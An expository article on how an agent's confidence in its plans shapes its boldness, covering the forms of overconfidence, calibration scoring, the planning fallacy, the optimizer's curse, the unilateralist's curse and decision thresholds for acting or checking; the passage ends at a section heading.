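# How an agent's confidence in its own plans changes how bold they are

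## What confidence in a plan is, and how its accuracy is measured

An agent's confidence in a plan is the probability it assigns to the plan succeeding. The agent can be a person, a company or a piece of software, as long as it estimates its chances and acts on the estimate. An agent that rates its chances highly tends to attempt more, stake more, plan further ahead and check less. Psychologists, economists, engineers and philosophers have all studied parts of this link, often using "confidence" to mean different things. Overconfident agents take on plans they should have rejected, while underconfidence makes agents pass up plans that would have worked.

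Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2013), in *How Do Judgmental Overconfidence and Overoptimism Shape Innovative Activity?*, built a laboratory version of the choice between a modest plan and a bold one. Each participant ran a virtual ice-cream stand for twenty periods. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that already worked, which was to sell orange ice cream in the business district, and gave the price, sugar content and resulting profit. The modest plan was to keep this recipe and fine-tune it, which could raise profit only a little. The bold plan was to try new flavours or a new location. The school was the most profitable location, but a manager who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other variables just to get back to the old profit.

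The owner of a real stand would face several separate choices, and each can be bold or timid. She would decide whether to leave the business district at all (the attempt), how much of her savings to put into the new site (the stake), how far to depart from the old recipe in one go (the strength), and how far ahead to commit, say to a year's lease rather than a week's trial (the horizon). She would also decide how much margin to keep, such as cash for a bad month, and how much checking to do first, by asking customers or selling a test batch.

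An agent can be bold in one respect and timid in another. An investor who puts one per cent of the fund into each of several long shots is making bold attempts but staking little on each. An engineer who builds a familiar kind of bridge with a thin safety factor is attempting something safe, but boldly leaves little margin for error. So the claim that confidence makes agents bolder is incomplete unless the kind of boldness is specified.

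### Four things that pass for confidence

If someone asks the stand owner how confident she is, she might report the chance that the new site will make money, how sure she is that moving there is her best option, or how firmly she holds her estimate. Or she might only mean that she doesn't much mind losing money.

Confidence in success and confidence in having picked the best plan are easy to run together. Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, retell a thought experiment by the philosopher William James, in which a hiker stuck in the Alps can get out only by leaping across a crevasse. Suppose her chance of clearing it is 20%, and that staying where she is means certain death. Then she should jump, and with a full run-up, since half a leap is worse than none. Her confidence in success should be 0.2 and her confidence that jumping is right should be close to 1. (James himself thought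 that believing in the leap would help it succeed, which is a separate claim.)

The agent wants the plan with the highest expected value. If a plan succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p times the value of success plus (1 − p) times the value of failure. A plan with a low p can still be the best choice if the alternatives have lower expected values. Likewise, fine-tuning the orange recipe may be 95% likely to raise profit and still be the wrong plan if another plan has a higher expected value.

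An agent that confuses the two may give up a long shot worth taking because it can't believe the plan will work. Or it may talk itself from 20% confidence up to 80% so that it can act wholeheartedly, and then rely on the 80% in its other decisions too, like a hiker who leaves her rope in her bag because she has convinced herself that she'll succeed.

Certainty about the estimate reflects how much evidence supports it. Krueger and Heck give the example of someone who puts an event at 60% and adds that the actual probability very likely lies between 50% and 70%. Two plans may both deserve an estimate of 60%. For the first, a long record of similar plans establishes that the chance is 60%. For the second, the chance is either 30% or 90%, and the agent has no idea which. If the agent gets a single attempt and must decide now, this difference is irrelevant, because either plan is 60% likely to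 work. It matters once the agent can learn more. A quick trial that would reveal whether the second plan's chance is 30% or 90% may be well worth running, but the agent would learn nothing new from a trial of the first plan, whose chance it already knows.

Willingness to take risks is separate from confidence. Suppose two people are offered a bet that each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, with $1,000 to gain or lose. One may accept and the other decline without either misjudging the odds. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* suggests that young people, who seem to make riskier choices, may tolerate risk better without rating their chances any higher. Krueger and Heck add that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is independent of risk, since a decision can be well or badly calibrated whether the venture is dangerous or safe. An observer who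 sees only a bold act therefore can't tell whether it comes from high confidence or a willingness to take risks.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Overconfidence has its own ambiguity. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), went through the psychological literature and found researchers using the word for three different errors:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success above what it is. A student believes she got five questions right out of ten when she got three.
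- Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others. A student believes she came top when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is exact. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure of having scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it.

About 64% of the empirical studies they counted dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and only 5% with overplacement.

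In Moore and Healy's experiment, 82 participants each took eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some medium and some hard. They overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes, getting 0.71 answers right on average but believing they had got 1.50. They slightly underestimated their scores on the easy ones, getting 8.86 right but believing they had got 8.64. The pattern reversed when they compared themselves with a randomly chosen earlier participant. They overplaced themselves by 0.48 points on easy quizzes and underplaced themselves by 1.36 points on hard ones. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about their own scores and worse information about everyone else's, so they estimate both as closer to what they expected beforehand, especially other people's.

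Overprecision occurred at every level of difficulty. Participants were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time, so the ranges were too narrow. "People are overconfident" is therefore a fair summary of the quiz results only for overprecision, because the direction of the other two errors depends on the task.

Each error most directly affects a different form of boldness. Overestimation makes an agent more likely to attempt a plan and to stake more on it. If the stand owner thinks plans with a 50% chance of success have a 70% chance, more plans look worth trying and each looks worth putting more money into.

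Overplacement matters where success means beating rivals. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) had 160 people take an easy quiz and a difficult one, then choose which to compete on for a prize. The odds of winning were better for those who ranked higher among the people who had made the same choice. Two-thirds chose the easy quiz. Participants underestimated their scores on the easy quiz (5.86 believed, 6.96 actual) and overestimated them on the difficult one (4.60 believed, 3.61 actual), so overestimation can't explain why they crowded into the easy one. Overplacement could, because they slightly overplaced themselves on the easy quiz and slightly underplaced themselves on the difficult one. This difference was small and not significant in a standardised version of the measure, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own, but a second experiment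 and data on real industries in the same paper support the same conclusion.

Overprecision leads an agent to leave less margin for error and to check its estimates less, since an agent that is sure of an estimate sees little reason to do either. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* gives the examples of managers who take on too much debt because they underestimate how volatile their firm's future is, and people who discount the views of others. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore measured the margin directly. They asked people to guess an uncertain quantity, penalized errors in one direction, either too high or too low, and measured how far people shifted their guesses towards the safe side. People shifted less than their actual knowledge warranted.

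But overprecision can also make an agent more timid. In the ice-cream game, Herz and colleagues found that more overprecise participants explored for shorter periods, tried fewer new flavours and earned less, presumably because they were too sure they already knew what the untried strategies would bring. Overoptimism, which in that study meant overestimating one's own performance, increased exploration as the theory predicted, but the effect was weak and mostly insignificant.

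When a single plan can only work or fail, a confidence rating can't separate overestimation from excessive certainty. Someone who gives 90% to a plan with a 60% chance has both overestimated her prospects and been too sure of her belief. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by asking for a quantity. A builder who says "thirty days, give or take two" can be wrong about the thirty (overestimation of his own speed) or about the two (overprecision), and researchers can tell which by comparing his estimates with the actual times.

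Researchers disagree about whether these errors reflect a single trait. Moore and Schatz, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *The three faces of overconfidence* (2018) reproduces, call it a mistake to assume that the errors share psychological origins. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* reports that each person has a common core of overconfidence that is stable across all three forms and over time. Li (2024) compared baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guesses of people's weights, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable from one task to the next, though these results deserve less weight because they come from a conference poster. Even those who argue for a common core concede that the correlations between individual measures are usually modest, so a person's record on one kind of task is a poor guide to her error on another. It is therefore safer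 to measure an agent's confidence on the kind of plan in question than to give the agent a general label.

The agent can't see any of these errors when it chooses. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions*, asked 402 Americans to predict, for each of 25 large stocks, which of five bands the coming week's price change would fall into. The two extreme bands had each come up in 19% of the previous hundred weeks and the middle one in 22%, and participants could see these frequencies. Picking an extreme band was mildly bold and lowered expected winnings by about three cents. Confident participants did it more often, and confidence predicted it better than overconfidence did. This is to be expected, because an agent acts on what it believes the chance to be. Whether that belief is too high also depends on the real chance,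 which has to be judged from a record of outcomes.

### Scoring a record of stated chances

An agent's probability estimates for its plans can be good in two ways, and they can be good in one way without the other. Calibration means that the estimates match how often plans succeed, so about 70% of the plans given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher probabilities to the plans that succeed than to those that fail.

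In a hypothetical set of twenty plans, twelve succeed, eight from the better ten and four from the worse ten. Four agents state the plans' chances of success in advance.

| Agent | Says of the better ten (8 succeed) | Says of the worse ten (4 succeed) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Too high | 100% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Too low | 60% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.24 |
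| Corrected | 80% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.20 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Twelve successes and eight failures make 96 pairs. For the agent whose stated chances are too high, the success has the higher figure in 48 pairs and the two tie in 40, so AUROC is (48 + 20)/96, or 0.71. Adding 20 points to every figure doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same.

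The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared distance between the stated chance and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. For the flat agent it is 0.6 × (0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.6)², which comes to 0.24. The score responds to calibration and discrimination at once, and in a case like this one it splits exactly into parts:

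Brier score = spread of outcomes + calibration error − sorting

The spread of outcomes is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every agent here. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated and actual success rates. Sorting is the average squared gap between each group's actual success rate and the overall 60%. Both are zero for the flat agent. The agent whose confidence is too high is off by 20 points everywhere, so its calibration error is 0.04. Its sorting is also 0.04, which exactly offsets that error.

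Three of the agents have the same Brier score, but they are not equally useful. The flat agent is perfectly calibrated but gives every plan the same confidence, so it can't choose between them. No correction based on its numbers alone can fix this, because every plan would still get the same number. The agents that are too high and too low give better plans higher confidence, and a constant shift of 20 points corrects them. Real errors are rarely so regular, and the size of the shift has to come from past results. But in general, miscalibration is easier to fix than an inability to tell plans apart. Good calibration means little until we know whether the agent is just reporting its average success rate.

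Ranking plans correctly is enough for choosing one from several with similar downsides and rewards, but not for deciding whether to attempt any of them. If an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 50%, the overconfident agent takes on all twenty plans, including ten that it should refuse. If the threshold is 70% instead, that agent chooses correctly, while the underconfident agent refuses every plan. The harm done by a given error in confidence therefore depends on the threshold.

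The Brier score also gives the agent no reason to overstate or understate its confidence. If it believes the chance is q and says p, its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. An agent that believes 70% and says 90% expects a penalty of 0.25, instead of 0.21 if it had said 70%. Moore and Healy used this type of payment in their quizzes. Participants gave a probability for each possible score from 0 to 10, and the payment works out to $2 minus the sum of squared errors across the eleven probabilities.

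### Why plans are harder to score than quiz answers

All of this requires an outcome to compare with each forecast, but a plan that the agent declines has no outcome. The stand owner who stays in the business district never learns how much the stand would have earned at the school.

Records of attempted plans tend to reveal overconfidence more readily than underconfidence. With the bar again at 70%, an overconfident agent that is certain of ten plans attempts them all, and the two that fail are evidence of its mistake. An underconfident agent that rates the same ten plans below 70% attempts none, so its record doesn't show that eight would have succeeded. A record made only of attempts therefore tends to make agents look more overconfident than they are across all the plans they considered.

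Measuring only the attempted plans distorts discrimination in a different way. The corrected agent, with the same bar, attempts the ten plans it rated at 80% and turns down the rest. The AUROC for those ten attempts is 0.5, because all ten have the same rating. The agent used its ability to tell better plans from worse ones when it chose what to attempt, so that ability doesn't show up in a comparison among the ten.

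Surveys of people who have already committed to a plan have this problem too. Cain and colleagues cite interviews with close to 3,000 entrepreneurs, of whom 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher and a third put it at 100%. Everyone in that sample had gone into business, so the survey left out people who considered the same trade, judged their chances poor and kept their jobs.

Cain and colleagues had everyone in their experiment take both quizzes before choosing which one to compete on, so they could calculate each person's expected prize in the contest they passed up. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have had a higher expected prize on the difficult one, by an average of $2.41. Only 11 of the 53 who chose the difficult quiz would have gained by switching. Outside a laboratory, the closest substitute is to try a few randomly chosen declined plans on a small scale,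 or to watch someone else try them. Another person's success is weak evidence, though, because it reflects their skill as well as the merits of the plan.

Confidence in large plans is also hard to check because there are few of them. Suppose a company gives each of its big projects a 70% chance of success when the true figure is 50%. There is about a 17% chance that seven or more of its first ten projects will succeed, which would make the company look well calibrated or even underconfident. The chance of seventy or more successes in a hundred projects is less than one in ten thousand, but no company completes that many big projects under one management. It can instead score smaller forecasts within each project, such as the cost of the foundations or the date of the first test. These accumulate faster, but accuracy on them doesn't guarantee accuracy about demand for the product.

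Finally, the agent's own actions affect the outcome. A student who gives herself a 60% chance of passing, gets worried and studies twice as hard may raise her real chance to 85%. If she passes, her forecast will look too low, though 60% may have been exactly right for the amount of work she had planned when she made it. A complacent student who studies less than she planned can make an accurate forecast look too high. The score is therefore meaningful only if the agent writes down the forecast before starting work and specifies the effort and resources it assumes.

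## Why agents overrate the plans they choose

An agent can overrate its chosen plan for two reasons. First, its forecasts may make all its plans look too good. Second, even if its forecasts are right on average, it will tend to pick plans it has overrated, because those look best.

### The inside view and the planning fallacy

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had named. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished even by then. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

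Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy in 1979. People believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to people taking an inside view, working through the steps of their plan and adding up how long they should take, instead of an outside view, estimating from how long similar projects took.

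Even a careful planner can overrate a plan by picturing its steps one at a time, because no single step seems likely to go wrong. If a plan has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to go smoothly, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

In a second study, 101 students named a school assignment and a personal task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They were 74% certain on average of finishing the assignment by the time they predicted, and 37% did. For personal tasks the figures were 70% and 43%. Buehler and colleagues warned some students that they would check the predictions, and this group was just as optimistic, so the optimism probably wasn't just an attempt to look good. But 81% of the students whose assignment had an external deadline met it. The students were overconfident about finishing by the time they predicted, and much less so, if at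 all, about handing the work in on time.

When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about what might get in the way and 7% about past experience. They could remember being late before, but they blamed temporary, one-off causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's, which made their past lateness seem irrelevant to the next assignment.

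Buehler and colleagues then tried to get students to use that experience. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each finished. Students who got no prompting predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Those who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments were still too optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0.

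However, the typical prediction in that third group was still off by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students left to themselves. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. This corrected the average, but individual predictions were no more accurate.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project within it.

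In 2004 the engineering firm Arup applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The existing forecast was £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Judging by similar projects, Arup estimated that the line had an even chance of costing less than £357 million and an 80% chance of costing less than £400 million. Arup warned that these figures were probably too low, because the project was at an early stage. The line opened three years late, in 2014, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view moved the forecast in the right direction, but even £400 million covered only about a quarter of the overrun. One project can't show whether the method is calibrated, since about one in five projects should exceed their 80% estimate.

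The essay *Planning Fallacy* calls the outside view a "fairly reliable" fix, as long as the project broadly resembles earlier ones. The tutorial experiment shows why that condition matters. Students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline. A forecast based on that memory would have given those with two weeks nearly 13 days, but they took about nine. New participants who predicted when students in the first group would finish were also too pessimistic, guessing 8.5 days on average instead of the actual 6.8.

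Forecasters often disagree about which reference class to use. Someone planning a psychology textbook could look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. A narrower class resembles the project more closely but contains fewer cases, and there is no rule for how narrow to go. An agent that already wants to go ahead can keep looking until it finds a class that makes its plan look good. A sensible precaution is to try several defensible classes and see whether the decision changes.

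Bent Flyvbjerg, who helped develop the method for transport projects, argued that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had underrated how often promoters deliberately "cook" forecasts to get ventures started. A promoter who understates a budget to win approval isn't overconfident, and showing her the record of past overruns won't change the figure she submits.

### Bold forecasts and timid choices

A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision, because optimism can offset excessive caution. Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, which causes both errors. They ignore how past plans turned out, so their forecasts are too optimistic. They also ignore the other gambles they will face in future, so their choices are too cautious. Over many gambles the gains and losses partly cancel, so the series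 is less risky, relative to its size, than any one gamble.

Suppose a manager considers projects that gain $200,000 if they work and lose $100,000 if they fail. They are worth doing on average if the chance of success is above one in three. But she looks at each one alone and gives losses double weight, so she approves only projects she thinks have more than a 50% chance of success. One project has a 45% chance and is worth $35,000 on average. Judging the project by its own details, she estimates 60% and approves it. After her company introduces reference class forecasting, she correctly estimates 45% and turns it down.

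The company has corrected her forecast and made her too cautious. To correct her choice as well, it would have to get her to judge such projects as a batch. A single project fails 55% of the time, but a batch of ten independent projects loses money only 27% of the time. This reasoning applies only if the projects are independent and the company can survive a run of early losses.

The manager's two errors cancelled out by luck. If she overrated every project's chance of success by 30 percentage points, she would approve some with a real chance of 25%, and those lose $25,000 on average.

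### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the stand owner from the ice-cream example estimates the monthly profit at ten possible sites with no optimistic bias, so her errors average zero. If she moves to the site with the highest estimate, she should still expect less profit than she estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose the error in an agent's estimate of each plan's value averages zero, and the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is truly best, which on average equals that plan's true value. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least the best plan's true value. The plan the agent picks can't be worth more than the best one, so on average the agent gets less than it estimated, unless the errors are too small ever to change which plan it picks.

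The size of the disappointment is easiest to calculate when all the plans have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between any two estimates then averages 2/√π, or 1.13. With three plans, the distance from the lowest estimate to the highest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, so it averages 1.69. Because the errors are symmetric, the highest estimate is on average half that distance, or 0.85, above the true value. For larger numbers of plans, the average has to be calculated numerically, and it is 1.54 for ten plans and about 2 for thirty. If the owner's ten sites would each earn $1,000 a month and her errors have a standard deviation of $300, she will on average expect about $1,460 a month from the site she picks and get $1,000.

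Real plans differ in value, which reduces how much an agent overrates the one it chooses. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, gave figures for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the errors, the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time and still overrates its choice by 0.54. At twice that spacing, it picks the best plan 92% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.21. The original paper had given the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05.

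The curse can outweigh even general pessimism. An agent that underrates plans by one standard deviation on average, and then picks the best-looking of ten equally good plans, will still overrate that plan by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

### Correcting for selection by shrinking the estimate

The owner's estimates are unbiased, because her estimates for sites worth $1,000 average $1,000. But they aren't calibrated, which would require the sites she estimates at $1,000 to be worth $1,000 on average. She needs calibration because when she chooses, she knows only her estimates.

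Shrinkage turns unbiased estimates into calibrated ones by moving each of them towards the average for plans of that kind. The right amount is the slope of the line that best predicts true values from estimates, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the estimates. If the errors are independent of the true values, the covariance is just the variance of the true values, and the variance of the estimates is that same variance plus the variance of the errors. With normal distributions this gives:

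Expected true value = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose the true profits of sites vary around $1,000 with a standard deviation of $400, and her errors still have a standard deviation of $300. Then k is 160,000/250,000, or 0.64, and she should treat an estimate of $1,600 as $1,384. On average, the best-looking of ten sites will have an estimate of about $1,770 and earn about $1,490, which is what the formula gives. She doesn't have to adjust for the number of sites, because the winning estimate tends to be higher when there are more of them, and the formula reduces a higher estimate by more.

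If all the estimates are equally reliable and are shrunk toward the same average, their order stays the same. Shrinkage then affects only whether the best plan is worth attempting and how much to stake on it. When reliability differs, the order can change. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice. An agent's estimate for a bold, untried plan is often unreliable like the labels on those nine boxes, because the agent has less experience to base it on.

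The correction depends on knowing how much the true values vary. If the owner thinks sites vary by $800 when they really vary by $400, she shrinks her estimates too little and still overrates the best of ten by about $180. If she thinks they vary by only $200, she shrinks too much, underrates the best site by about $255, and may turn down a profitable move. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the spread of true values from the plans themselves. In a simple case the owner can subtract the variance of her errors from the variance of her estimates, though with only ten sites the result will be rough.

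The formula also shows how to combine the inside and outside views. The reference class supplies the average and the spread, and the details of the plan supply the estimate. The thesis students' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, so the forecasts were a good guide to who would finish sooner. Giving every student the class average of 55 days would have discarded that information. But shrinkage assumes that errors average zero, and these forecasts were about 22 days too short on average. A supervisor should add those 22 days to each forecast before shrinking it.

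### When the most optimistic member decides

Selection has the same effect when the estimates come from different people. Thaler (1988) describes 48 classroom auctions of jars, each worth $8, though the bidders didn't know this. Their guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, about two dollars more than a jar was worth.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extended the idea to groups whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can launch an initiative alone, and each does so if they estimate its value to be positive. Whether the group acts then depends on its most optimistic member. In one of the paper's examples, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, but Thomas Austin did so in 1859, and the dozen or two he brought started a plague.

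In their model, each member's estimate is the true value V plus an independent error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of N members launches a harmful initiative is 1 − F(−V)^N. For an initiative with a value of −1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, that chance is 16% with one member, about 50% with four, and 97% with twenty. Members who share information make similar errors, which would weaken the effect.

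Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member should estimate the value assuming that their own estimate is the highest in the group. If true values are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best policy for two members is to act only on estimates above 0.54. For four members, the threshold rises to 1.

The curse makes groups too timid when any member can block an initiative, because the most pessimistic member decides. With five veto holders, there is a 58% chance that at least one will underestimate an initiative worth +1 and block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as a possible example, though national interest explains some of those.

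Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing: rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their remedy. We can't tell from the model how much harm the curse does, because that depends on how many of the disputed initiatives are harmful and whether anyone can undo them.

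### The hard-easy effect

The main evidence that people also underrate their chances is the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, as Moore and Healy's quiz takers were. If the same holds for plans, an agent will attempt too many difficult projects and hesitate over routine ones that would almost certainly work.

Part of the effect may be a statistical artefact. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty plans a 70% chance of success. By luck, nine of the first ten succeed and only five of the second ten. A researcher who uses these results to label the first ten easy and the second ten hard will find the forecaster 20 points underconfident on the easy plans and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones, although every forecast was right. The ends of the scale cause a similar problem, because someone who gets 95% of answers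 right can overestimate their accuracy by at most five points but can underestimate it by far more.

Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in 2000 that the effect almost disappears once researchers control for such problems. Juslin had earlier argued that the bias comes from how researchers choose their questions, and that people are well calibrated when the questions are a random sample from a natural environment.

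Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by fixing the difficulty of each task in advance, or by using one set of results to sort the tasks and another to score the forecasts. Neither method removes the limit at the top of the scale, and Moore and Healy's participants were already close to that limit on the easy quizzes.

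## Whether to act, check first or decline

An agent that has estimated a plan's chances can go ahead, decline, or spend resources to find out more first. Its confidence affects this choice by changing both how good the plan looks and how useful more information seems.

### The success threshold

Suppose a plan gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, and the agent could instead take a safe alternative worth S. If the chance of success is p, the plan is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. Attempting it beats the alternative when that is more than S, which rearranges to:

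p > (S + L) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the success threshold. If G is 100, L is 300 and S is 0, the threshold is 300/400, or 75%. A better alternative raises the threshold, so if S is 20, the agent needs an 80% chance of success. For the hiker stuck in the Alps, staying put is as bad as falling, so S equals −L and the threshold is zero. Any chance of clearing the crevasse then justifies the leap.

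An agent that believes the first plan has an 80% chance of success when the true figure is 60% goes ahead expecting to gain 20, but loses 60 on average. An agent with the opposite error, believing 60% when the true figure is 80%, declines and forgoes an average gain of 20. Overconfidence does more harm here only because of the numbers chosen. A wrong decision leaves an agent worse off, on average, by G + L times the distance between the true chance and the threshold, which is 4 for every percentage point here. The true chance is 15 points below the threshold for the first agent and 5 points above it for the second.

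With these payoffs, attempting a hopeless plan loses 300, while declining a certain success forgoes only 100, so the worst mistake from boldness is larger than the worst from timidity. If the gain were 300 and the loss 100, the threshold would be 25% and timidity could do more damage. Many grant applications are like this, since they risk a week's work for years of research funding.

An error in the agent's confidence doesn't affect this decision if its estimate and the true chance of success are on the same side of the threshold. An agent that gives a plan a 99% chance when the true chance is 80% will rightly attempt it, though it may then risk too much on it. Similarly, an agent is right to decline a plan it gives a 10% chance, even if the true chance is 60%.

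Risk aversion also changes the threshold, as it did for the manager who gave losses double weight. The formula still applies to her if G, L and S measure how much each outcome matters to her.

### What a check is worth

A check is only useful if its result could change the decision. The most it can be worth is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would make on average if it learned the outcome before choosing, minus what it would make by choosing now. If U is the plan's uncertain value, E stands for an average and declining is worth 0, this is:

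E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose carrying out a plan is worth either +10 or −10, with a 60% chance of +10. Going ahead without checking gains 2 on average. An agent that learned the outcome first would go ahead only in the good cases and gain 6 on average, so the check is worth 4. An overconfident agent that puts the chance of +10 at 95% expects 9 without the check and 9.5 with it, so it values the check at 0.5. If checking lowers the agent's result by 1, this agent skips the check that would have exposed a bad plan, and gains 2 on average instead of 5.

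Underconfidence can cause too much checking or too little. An agent values the check most, at 5, when it thinks the plan has a 50% chance of success, which is the success threshold for this plan. The value falls as its estimate moves away from 50% in either direction. An underconfident agent that estimates 5% values the check at 0.5 and declines the plan without checking. But one that estimates 60% when the true chance is 95% values the check at 4, although it is really worth 0.5.

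A cheap, reliable check can protect an agent from moderate overconfidence or underconfidence. In the earlier case with the 75% threshold, the agent that puts its chance of success at 80% and the one that puts it at 60% both value a perfect check at 60. If the check costs 10, both buy it. The overconfident agent then makes 50 on average instead of losing 60, and the underconfident one makes 70 instead of nothing. An agent that puts its chance at 97% values the same check at only 9, so it doesn't buy the check and remains unprotected.

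Most checks are sometimes wrong, which makes high confidence more of a problem. Suppose a plan gains 10 if it works and loses 10 if it fails, and a check predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time. An agent that is 60% confident the plan will work drops it after a bad result, so the check raises its expected payoff by 2. For an agent that is 95% confident, a bad result lowers its confidence only to 83%. It goes ahead whatever the result, so the check adds nothing to its expected payoff.

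When checking reduces the payoff, the agent needs two thresholds instead of one. If a perfect check reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should decline when its confidence is below 10%, check between 10% and 90%, and act at once above 90%. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer applied the same approach to medicine. A doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing if it is likely enough, and test in between. The two thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

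According to *The threshold model revisited*, clinicians don't widely use the model in practice, and they tend to act above or below the thresholds it prescribes. A doctor who treats without testing may therefore be too sure of the diagnosis, or may weigh the harms differently.

### Confidence and information seeking in people

Confident people tend to look for less information, but they are also right more often, so they may simply need less. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated confidence from accuracy. They used a visual judgement, such as whether a set of shapes is redder or bluer on average, which can be difficult because the evidence is weak (the average is close to the midpoint) or inconsistent (the colours vary widely). The researchers matched the two conditions for accuracy, and people were less confident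 when the evidence was inconsistent.

Twenty participants could then ask for more information before answering. They asked more often in the low-confidence condition, even though they were no less accurate there. A preregistered replication with 50 people found the same.

In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), people could give up 1 point to see an easier version of the shapes. They gained 5 points for a correct answer and lost 5 for an error, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers recorded brain activity in 15 people and trained a classifier to distinguish high from low confidence, which could also predict when people would ask to look again. However, the two conditions in this study differed slightly in accuracy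 and not significantly in confidence, so the 2018 experiments are better evidence that confidence itself drives the decision to look again.

Those judgements take a few seconds, and the evidence about larger decisions is less clear. *Thinking without knowing* cites a finding that consumers who thought they knew more were less likely to use a website about home-buying and mortgages, and spent less time on it when they did, though some of them may really have known more. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* reports an experiment comparing people who were given no knowledge about a disease, a little, or more. Those given a little were the least likely to seek further information, by 15 percentage points compared with those given none and 22 compared with those given more. We would expect this if a little knowledge raises confidence more than accuracy.

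These studies show that confidence influences how much people check. They don't show how much harm persistent overconfidence or underconfidence does by making people check badly, and *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that there is little direct evidence of this.

### Letting someone else decide

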